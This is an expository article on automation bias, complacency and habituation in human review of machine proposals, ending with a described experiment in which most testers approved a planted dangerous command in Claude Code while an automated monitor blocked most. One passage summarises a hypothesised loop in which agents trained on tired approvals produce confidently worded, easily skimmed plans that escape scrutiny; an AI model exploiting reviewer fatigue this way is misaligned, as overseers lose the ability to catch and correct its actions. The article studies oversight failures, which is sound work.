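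Sketching did not guarantee a safe or efficient route in the third case either. One pilot went east around the whole storm, which used 24% more fuel than a reasonable western route. Another chose the poor route between the storms without any suggestion from the computer. He had zoomed in on the map, which had helped others in the first case, but here he compared only the next possible legs and never compared east with west.

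In the fourth case, the northern route was three minutes faster and used about 2% less fuel, but the southern route left more room for the storm to move. Pilots disagreed about whether the saving was worth the risk. Seven in the automatic group chose the northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, but this difference is far too small to mean much. There were few sensible routes to choose from, so the computer could contribute less and may have had less influence on the pilots.

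#### How much weight the counts can bear

"Four times as many" means four pilots instead of one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for that comparison. A Fisher exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.30, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. The counts for pilots who received the suggestion automatically and those who had to ask for it also differed by only one. The third case therefore can't separate the effect of an early suggestion from that of having computer-generated routes at all.

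The first case is better statistical evidence that a computer's proposal changes what professionals choose. The claim that it leads them to choose badly depends more on the recordings from the third case. Those recordings are unusually informative, but a pilot who didn't mention the forecast may still have thought about it, and none of the pilots were in a real aircraft with a storm ahead.

The researchers then ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and help crews change them, which they describe in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) consider both groups and conclude that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can influence both how they understand the situation and how they evaluate alternatives.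 Brittleness is their term for a system's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. The usual safeguard is to leave the final decision to a person, but they argue that the system's own suggestion can weaken it.

In the 1994 paper, Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer suggest the best route on each side of a storm, so that the person has to look at the data to choose between them. They had not tested this, and they warned that people might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

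### The same accuracy with a lower threshold

The flight-planning studies compare final choices, but a recommendation can also change how much evidence a person requires without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for this change using two measures from signal detection theory, sensitivity and criterion.

Researchers showed 290 online participants sets of 16 words, including misleading ones, and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. Participants did ten practice trials with feedback, then ten test trials without it. A control group had no AI assistance. Three groups received an AI recommendation. One received it alone, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. The AI's answers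 came from GPT-4 and were calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

In this experiment, "yes" means that the theme is present. It does not mean that the participant agrees with the AI, whose recommendation could be yes or no. The control group's criterion was 1.16, which is a strong leaning towards no. All three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to say yes:

| Condition | Change in criterion from the control group |
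|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Exploration tools, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. People who received only a recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per decision, and those who explored without one were the slowest, at 48.5. Participants with a plain or explained recommendation lowered their thresholds between practice and test, while the control group and the group without recommendations did not. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation may act as a "moving anchor".

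#### Is a lower threshold a harm?

A criterion of zero favours neither answer. It is also the best criterion when yes and no are equally likely to be right and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The control group's criterion was far above zero, so the recommendations moved people towards zero.

As an invented example, suppose that a participant's sensitivity is 1 and that half of the sets contain the theme. With a criterion of 1.16, she would find the theme in about 25 of every 100 sets that have it and wrongly report it in 5 of every 100 that don't. Lowering the criterion by 0.34, as in the group with explanations, would raise these numbers to about 37 and 9. She would find 12 more real themes but report 4 or 5 more false ones. That is an improvement unless a false report does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a missed theme.

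Benk and Miller introduce their study with forensic analysts who match suspects to digital evidence. A false report there can accuse an innocent person, which could well be more than two and a half times as bad as a missed match. The lower threshold might be an improvement for a doctor deciding whom to call back for a cheap and harmless second test. The experiment used word puzzles and didn't specify how bad each kind of error would be, so it can't show which case applies. The paper's term, "hidden bias", seems too strong as a general description, and "hidden change of policy" might be fairer. That would still be a problem for an organisation that has set a standard of proof, because a change to the software could lower the standard without anyone deciding to.

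The cause of the shift is also less certain than the shift itself. People in the control group rarely answered yes. If the AI answered yes more often, following it some of the time would lower people's measured criterion, even without lowering their standard of evidence. An AI that very rarely answered yes might have raised the criterion instead.

Benk and Miller also report that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted sensitivity but not the criterion. But the participants were members of the public who differed in how much they knew about such puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists or pilots.

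### Judging before or after seeing the answer

If a proposal influences people because they see it early, showing it later may reduce that influence. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who identified findings in X-ray images with the help of an AI. In one arrangement, the radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start. In the other, they recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings and could then revise it.

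Radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. The extra step did not slow them down. Answering first seems to have kept the radiologists more independent of the AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad. They may have anchored on their own first answer instead of the AI's.

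Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reviewer or the computer is more likely to be right. In the third flight-planning case, more independence would have helped the pilots, because they knew something about Texas thunderstorms that the computer did not account for. In the second case, more independence would have led some pilots to keep flying into a headwind.

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report weak evidence against having people write their own plan before they see the tool's. Weasel was a tool for military planners that listed the courses of action an enemy might take, given the user's assumptions. Eighteen members of the Air Force and Army, each with at least a year's experience, worked through three scenarios using three methods. In one method, they saw Weasel's list before writing their own. In the other two, they wrote their own list first, and then could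 either choose between the two lists or revise theirs. Two evaluators scored the results.

Weasel improved the planners' lists overall (p = 0.018), mainly by helping the 13 less experienced planners. In one scenario, however, it left out every plan in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Only one person made that omission when working by hand, but three or five did with Weasel's help (the paper gives both numbers). Four of the five had written their own list before seeing Weasel's, so planning first did not prevent them from copying its mistake.

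Two of the three methods involved planning first, so about two-thirds of the copied mistakes would come from those methods even if order made no difference. The actual share, four out of five, is close to that. The result doesn't support planning first, but with so few people it can't show that planning first fails. The type of error may also matter. Hayes and colleagues point out that Weasel's mistake was an incomplete list, and that average quality did not fall in that scenario, whereas the flight-planning tool had recommended a single dangerous route. Gaps in a list may also be harder to notice than a route drawn between two storms. Three of the five people who copied the omission were experts, and the study had only five experts.

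#### Time to move away from the proposal

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether giving people more time helps them adjust sufficiently from an AI's answer. Participants predicted whether students would pass or fail while seeing an AI's prediction, and the researchers varied the time allowed for each case. With more time, participants were more likely to depart from the AI's wrong predictions.

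Reviewers' time is usually limited, so Rastogi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount, giving more to cases in which the AI is less confident. In a second experiment, this schedule, combined with an explanation of it, improved decisions when the AI had low confidence and was wrong. In the trip example, the assistant might let the traveller move quickly past a routine fare but make her pause at the message to the client, because the assistant is unsure what arrival time to promise.

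The method is only as reliable as the system's confidence estimates. The flight-planning tool did not account for uncertainty in the forecast, so it would have had no basis for marking its eastern route as doubtful. A schedule based on its confidence would have given the pilots little time to review the suggestion that needed it most.

#### What comes first on the screen

Approval requests usually open with a summary, with any supporting detail underneath or behind a link. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of that order using product pages from Amazon. They asked 278 participants to judge a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags on behalf of a friend. Participants first saw the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. They rated the product on a five-point scale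 at every stage. The researchers rewrote the summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

Both the AI summary and the reviews moved opinions, but the summary's effect depended heavily on its position. In the paper's statistical model, the summary moved attitudes towards its own verdict by about 0.89 points when it came before the reviews and by about 0.39 when it came after. The reviews had roughly the same effect in either position. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, particularly when they came first.

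The summary lost influence when it came second, but the reviews did not, so the second source having less to add can't be the whole explanation. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. People could therefore overcome the first impression the summary gave them by reading the material behind it. The experiment showed them that material, but an approval screen may not. A traveller who reads only "hotel well reviewed, near airport" before pressing "Approve" never sees the reviews that might correct that impression.

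A shopping opinion is a much smaller matter than a flight plan, and the participants spent no real money. First impressions also do not always matter. Beck and colleagues varied the quality of the AI's first three suggestions in their emissions task, and this made no difference to how people handled the later ones. That experiment tested whether early experience of an AI affects later judgements of it. Each table still came with the AI's figure already in view, so we can infer little from the result about whether the figure itself acted as an anchor.

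People may also be poor judges of how much a proposal has influenced them. Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the sources by how helpful they had been, and compared the rankings with the changes in their ratings. In about 28% of cases, the AI summary had changed a participant's rating more than the reviews had, but the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. The opposite mismatch occurred in about 5%. Someone might knowingly be swayed by a summary she did not find helpful, so these mismatches don't prove that participants misjudged its influence. Even so, a company would learn more about whether its approval screen influences reviewers by hiding the proposal from some of them until they had answered than by asking them.

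## How reliance on automation lets errors through

A proposal can anchor people even if they don't trust its source, whereas people rely on a machine because it is usually right. If the assistant has booked thirty trips without a mistake, checking the thirty-first as closely as the first would waste the traveller's time. But the summary looks much the same whether the assistant has read the client's latest email or missed it.

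Reliance and anchoring often occur together, and few experiments separate them. In principle, an experimenter could tell reviewers that a proposal was randomly generated. They should then stop deferring to it, though it might still anchor them. Reliance can also lead to omission errors, where there may be no proposal to act as an anchor. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, links automation bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

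### From a good record to a missed cue

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments from two lines of research, one on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that seems to work, and the other on automation bias. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

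In their account, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the automated one has worked well enough that it no longer seems to need their attention. Each good booking gives the traveller another reason to trust the assistant, and she also has a meeting to prepare for, so her attention moves there.

Her checks can then fail in two ways. She may stop opening the client's emails before she approves a trip. Or she may open the latest one, see the word "Friday", and not notice that the flight is for a Thursday meeting. In a log of her clicks, the second failure would look like a careful check.

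When a reviewer skips a check, usually nothing was wrong, so no harm results and she becomes a little more likely to skip the next one. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. Noticing a failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one, since trust drops quickly and recovers slowly, but a failure she misses doesn't change the habit. People also monitor a system more closely when its reliability varies than when it stays constant, so a system that almost never fails may be the hardest kind to supervise.

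Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The early experiments support this, with one partial exception.

### Students, pilots and a fallible aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known of those experiments in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, her report to NASA on the project. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. There were 100 such events in all.

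Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
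| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it, and followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student with the aid never followed a wrong instruction. Students with the aid still did better overall, because they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. They would have been better off without it only if a mistake on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

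The students failed to check the aid even though they thought it could miss events. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. Those who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though a correlation among 39 people can't show that the belief caused the errors.

The researchers' work with professional pilots is stronger evidence than their work with students, who were pressing buttons for course credit and had little at stake. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without reporting it, and the pilots missed about 55% of those failures. When the display falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics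 Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a real fire. The same pilots said in interviews that they would respond to such a warning by reducing the engine's power to idle, not by shutting it down.

A pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, so it is reasonable to be somewhat willing to act on a doubtful warning. But these pilots had described a safer response and did not use it.

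#### Failing to look or failing to believe

Someone who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the other evidence, or may have given it too little weight. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by showing people both sources. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

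On average, participants favoured neither source. They generally followed whichever was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equal. A version in which 69 students considered an overheating car gave almost the same average. The students who followed wrong instructions in the simulator had therefore probably not checked the gauges, which fits the attention account. But choosing on paper with nothing else to do is much easier than flying, so a busy person might still give the computer too much weight.

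Skitka tested whether a crewmate or reminders to check the automation would reduce errors, using 144 other students who worked alone or in pairs. The number of errors did not differ significantly when students had a second crew member, were told they must verify everything, or saw the word "Verify" beside each recommendation. Students taught about omission and commission errors followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 after normal training) but missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training may therefore be slightly too strong for commission errors, although these students still followed many of the wrong instructions.

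### Radiologists and doctors

More recent results from medicine follow the same pattern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how likely an image is to show cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

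| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that no real AI system produced the suggestions. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often medical AI was wrong in 2023 or is wrong now. It also compared bad advice with good advice. Some of the gap reflects how much correct suggestions helped, so the harm compared with working alone was probably smaller.

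*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals, who made significantly less accurate diagnoses when given wrong AI advice than when working without AI.

Experience protects against automation errors more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI's findings. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 in 30 as unremarkable without its findings and 7 in 30 with them. Very experienced readers rated 19 in 30 as unremarkable both times. With so few readers, the difference between the groups may partly reflect who took part.

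Eye-tracking can show whether people stop looking when they rely on automation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Their eye movements on those images changed much less, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations a second, with each fixation lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56.

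The readers therefore looked almost as much as before but found far fewer cancers. They may have looked at the tumour without noticing it. Or they may have noticed something but judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it, which would mean they applied a stricter criterion for recalling patients. The second explanation has some support. Among healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, so they may have become less willing to recall anyone. Every reader worked without the AI first, which makes it harder to separate the AI's effect from that of a second reading.

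#### Doctors using language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and evaluating their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group saw the original recommendations. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six.

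Doctors offered ChatGPT's original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed recommendations in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the three flawed ones would be about 28 points. The doctors could ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have without it.

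*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy in a later trial. The 72 doctors, all trained in AI, received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

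Three other language models rated each case. Their ratings could be a good way to direct a doctor's limited attention, but they shift some of her reliance from one model to three others. The ratings will help least with mistakes that all four models make, and a green light beside such a mistake could make her even less likely to catch it.

### Loss of practice

In the experiments described so far, people had the skill to catch at least some of the errors. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process plants, explains how they can lose it. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest, including emergencies, to the operator. Handling an emergency takes skills that operators used to practise in the daily work the machine now does. The first operators of an automated plant can still use what they learned by running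 it manually, but their successors may never learn those skills.

A reviewer who trusts a system more will approve its plans on less evidence. In signal-detection terms, this is a change in her criterion, whereas losing practice reduces her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell good plans from bad. Making her more suspicious could correct the first problem but not the second, because she would reject more of the sound plans as well as more of the flawed ones.

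Stephen Casner's team used a Boeing 747-400 simulator to study how lack of practice affects the skills of 16 airline pilots. The researchers varied the amount of automation, introduced failures, and asked the pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about, according to Inside Science. Casner distinguishes hand-eye skills, which tend to last, from cognitive skills, which require a person to stop and think. He told Inside Science that the pilots were fairly good at noticing faulty instruments but weaker at working out what had gone wrong. Reviewing a plan depends mostly on cognitive skills. But the simulator sessions could not show how well the same pilots could troubleshoot earlier in their careers, and Casner also said that pilots are taught little troubleshooting.

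#### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They say that overseeing an agent requires close attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task, and that extended use of agents weakens all three, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". This position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence for its claims varies a good deal.

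| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Long use of automation can weaken skills, vigilance and critical thinking | Other researchers' studies in several fields |
| People who write essays with a language model show lower brain connectivity | Early evidence from brain recordings during essay writing |
| Experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents | A study of developers, along with developers' own accounts |
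| Overseeing agents wears down the ability to oversee them | Inference from the evidence above |
| Training on poor approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Argument only |

The last claim describes a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well. The developer records her approval as a success and uses it to train the next version of the agent. That version produces simpler, more confidently worded plans, which she is even less likely to question. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers reward approval and approval no longer reflects careful review. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". They suggest checking whether an agent's plans become more confidently worded or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue, but they have not done so.

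They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The claim about oversight also needs a more direct test, such as comparing people who spend a year approving an agent's work with people who spend the year doing that work themselves.

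Mitchell and colleagues propose some remedies that don't depend on settling this. Employers could have reviewers regularly do the task without AI, or plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors would also provide the figures that ordinary approval logs lack. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

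### When people reject good advice

People can also rely on machines too little. In a 2015 paper that gave algorithm aversion its name, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, including wrong ones. Those participants were less willing than others to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes both automation bias and aversion as influences on how doctors use AI.

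Aversion and over-reliance may affect different people. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, in some cases with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, but this levelled off among people who knew more. A short course might therefore move a wary beginner towards over-reliance, although a survey of the public is only a rough guide to how pilots or doctors would behave.

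Doctors, too, sometimes make little use of good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have distrusted its answers or asked it the wrong questions, but either way they missed most of the possible benefit.

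Copying is also hard to find in real clinics. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish clinical notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and the two groups of doctors did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about whether doctors would let the chatbot's rare errors through, because a doctor who copies a correct assessment may write much the same note as one who reached it herself.

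The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Measured against that better performer, combinations tended to lose accuracy on decisions and to gain when the task was to create something. They also tended to beat both when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, before agents were common, and we can't predict the result of any one task from an average over so many.

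### When deferring is rational

Whether a reviewer should defer depends on how often the machine is right and how well she can spot its mistakes. Let p be the share of its proposals that are right, b the share of wrong proposals that she corrects, and a the share of right proposals that she replaces with something wrong. If she always defers, the share of correct outcomes is p. If she reviews, it is

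p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Reviewing gives more correct outcomes only when

b / a > p / (1 − p)

This can be demanding. In the second set of the mammography experiment, 70% of the suggestions were right, so b had to be at least 2.33 times a. The figures below are based on the assumption that the published percentages are for that set.

| Radiologists | a | b | b / a | Correct ratings overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
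| Inexperienced | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 0.187 | 0.248 | 1.33 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 0.177 | 0.455 | 2.57 | 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have made 70% of the ratings correct. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The less experienced ones rejected too many correct suggestions and corrected too few wrong ones to beat that figure. Relying less on the suggestions would have helped them only if they had also become better at telling which ones were wrong.

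If the suggestions had been right 95% of the time, b would have had to be at least 19 times a. With the same abilities, even the very experienced group would have done much better by copying the suggestions, unless missing a wrong one did more than about seven times as much harm as replacing a right one. Missing a wrong suggestion might do that much harm in cancer screening, particularly if it would send a patient with a tumour home. The abilities would probably change too, since people who trust a system more overrule it less often, whether it is right or wrong.

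A reviewer who can't recognise the machine's errors can reasonably approve everything, but her approval then provides almost no protection, and the company is wrong to count it as a second check.

Unlike most of the radiologists, Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges and a map that were always right. A student who followed the aid on every event would have scored 88 out of 100, more than the average of 83.68 for students working alone. But a student who glanced at the gauges and map before following each instruction could have caught all six wrong ones. Catching the six unannounced events was harder because it meant watching the instruments all the time. Similarly, the traveller can check the meeting date by opening one email, but if the assistant doesn't mention her passport, she has to think of it herself.

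## How repeated requests wear down attention

Suppose the traveller's assistant now uses permission prompts, asking before each booking, message and calendar change. She can catch a wrong date by opening one email, but she may not bother on the fiftieth request. Nearly every request is harmless, and after a few weeks she may press "Allow" before reading what it is for.

Repeated requests wear down attention partly through habituation, in which a person's response to a signal weakens as it recurs. Habituation differs from learned carelessness, in which people skip a check because skipping it has never caused them a problem, and from tiredness, which dulls the response to new signals as well as familiar ones. A break should help a tired reviewer, but a habituated one may need fewer requests, or requests that look different.

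### Habituation to security warnings

Most of the evidence comes from warnings in web browsers and on phones. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2006 laboratory study in which 15 of 22 people quickly clicked through a browser warning without reading it. Only one participant could later recall what the warning said.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed the decline in attention over a longer period. The researchers put 15 people in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and showed them 40 security warnings, each four times a day, among pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the others varied, with a symbol, a red background or one of two animations. The researchers also showed new pictures every day to separate habituation from tiredness. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as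 the warnings recurred, and people's eyes stopped at fewer points per viewing, about 9.1 on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. It declined more slowly for the warnings that varied.

A second experiment measured behavior by having 102 students install and rank three phone apps each weekday for three weeks. The apps came from a store that the researchers had secretly built, which listed what each app would be allowed to do before it was installed. After passing a quiz on the rules, the students had to refuse any app that could delete their photos, charge their credit card, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. Students who always saw the same layout refused 87% of the forbidden apps at first and 55% at the end. Among students whose layout kept changing, the refusal rate fell from 87% to 76%.

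The students still cared about the forbidden permissions, rating their concern at 6 out of 7 on average in a survey afterwards. Learned carelessness may explain some of the decline, because nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a forbidden app. But that was true of both groups, so the 21-point gap between them at the end probably came from the changing layout. The experiment may understate the problem for software agents, since more than a third of its warnings involved a forbidden permission, while a programmer may see hundreds of harmless requests for each harmful one.

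Experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation also carries over from ordinary notifications to security warnings, and that this may happen even when people can consciously tell the two apart. A traveller who dismisses fare updates all day may therefore respond less to a request for payment. Giving security warnings a distinct appearance, or requiring a different action to dismiss them, reduced the effect.

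### Warnings that people heed

These laboratory results suggest that most people ignore most warnings, but data from ordinary browsing were more encouraging. In May and June 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox.

| Warning | Share that users clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox: harmful or fraudulent site | About 10% |
| Chrome: fraudulent site | 18.0% |
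| Chrome: harmful site | 23.2% |
| Firefox: browser cannot verify the site's identity | 33.0% |
| Chrome: browser cannot verify the site's identity | 70.2% |

Warnings about harmful and fraudulent sites were almost always correct, and most people heeded them. Warnings that a site's identity could not be verified were much less reliable. The cause was often a mistake by the site's owner rather than an attack, so clicking through could be sensible.

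One possible cause of the large gap between Firefox and Chrome in click-through rates for identity warnings is that Firefox could store a user's decision to accept a particular site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times. Firefox would record two warnings and one click-through, a rate of 50%. Chrome would record ten warnings and nine click-throughs, a rate of 90%, though the person made the same choices in both. A coding agent that asks again each time it runs a harmless test would raise its approval rate in the same way.

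People clicked through the most common identity error fastest. About half of those click-throughs took 1.7 seconds or less, compared with 2.7 seconds for the rarer expired-certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to warning fatigue, but some users may have recognised a site they visited often. After Google redesigned Chrome's identity warning, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, so a high click-through rate need not be permanent.

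#### Drug alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software interrupts doctors with alerts about allergies, duplicate prescriptions and drugs that interact. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override is often correct, for example when the patient has already taken both drugs safely for years. In 2014, Karen Nanji's team examined alerts in outpatient care and found that doctors had overridden about half of them. The team judged about half of those overrides appropriate.

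In a 2017 study of primary-care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the more alerts clinicians received, the less likely they were to accept them, particularly when many were repeats. They found no gradual decline in responses to a newly introduced alert, so time alone did not wear the clinicians down. The better explanation seems to be that they received too many alerts that told them nothing new. If so, removing the useless alerts would help more than redesigning them.

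### When the harmful request is rare

A reviewer may miss a harmful request even if no two requests look alike. Airport screeners, for example, are more likely to miss a weapon when weapons are rare, even though they never see the same bag twice. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

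Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes it as difficult to reduce. Targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of how rarity shifts the criterion for reporting a target.

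Such a shift can be reasonable, because when almost every bag is safe, a screener makes fewer mistakes by requiring stronger evidence before opening one. But inattention also plays a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10% or 50% of trials contained a target. Their 60 participants missed rare targets mainly when their minds had wandered. A reviewer whose mind has wandered may miss even a blatant problem that someone with only a higher threshold would still catch.

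An agent that seldom attempts anything harmful will probably do less damage than one that often does, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its harmful actions. At the miss rates in Wolfe's study, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if there were 500 to find, and 3 if there were only 10. But a company that switches to a safer agent can't assume that reviewers who caught 93% of the old agent's mistakes will also catch 93% of the new one's.

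### Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the data behind the change.

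Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

To test whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

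Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The remaining figures in this table follow from how often the testers and the check disagreed, which Anthropic also reports.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
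| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

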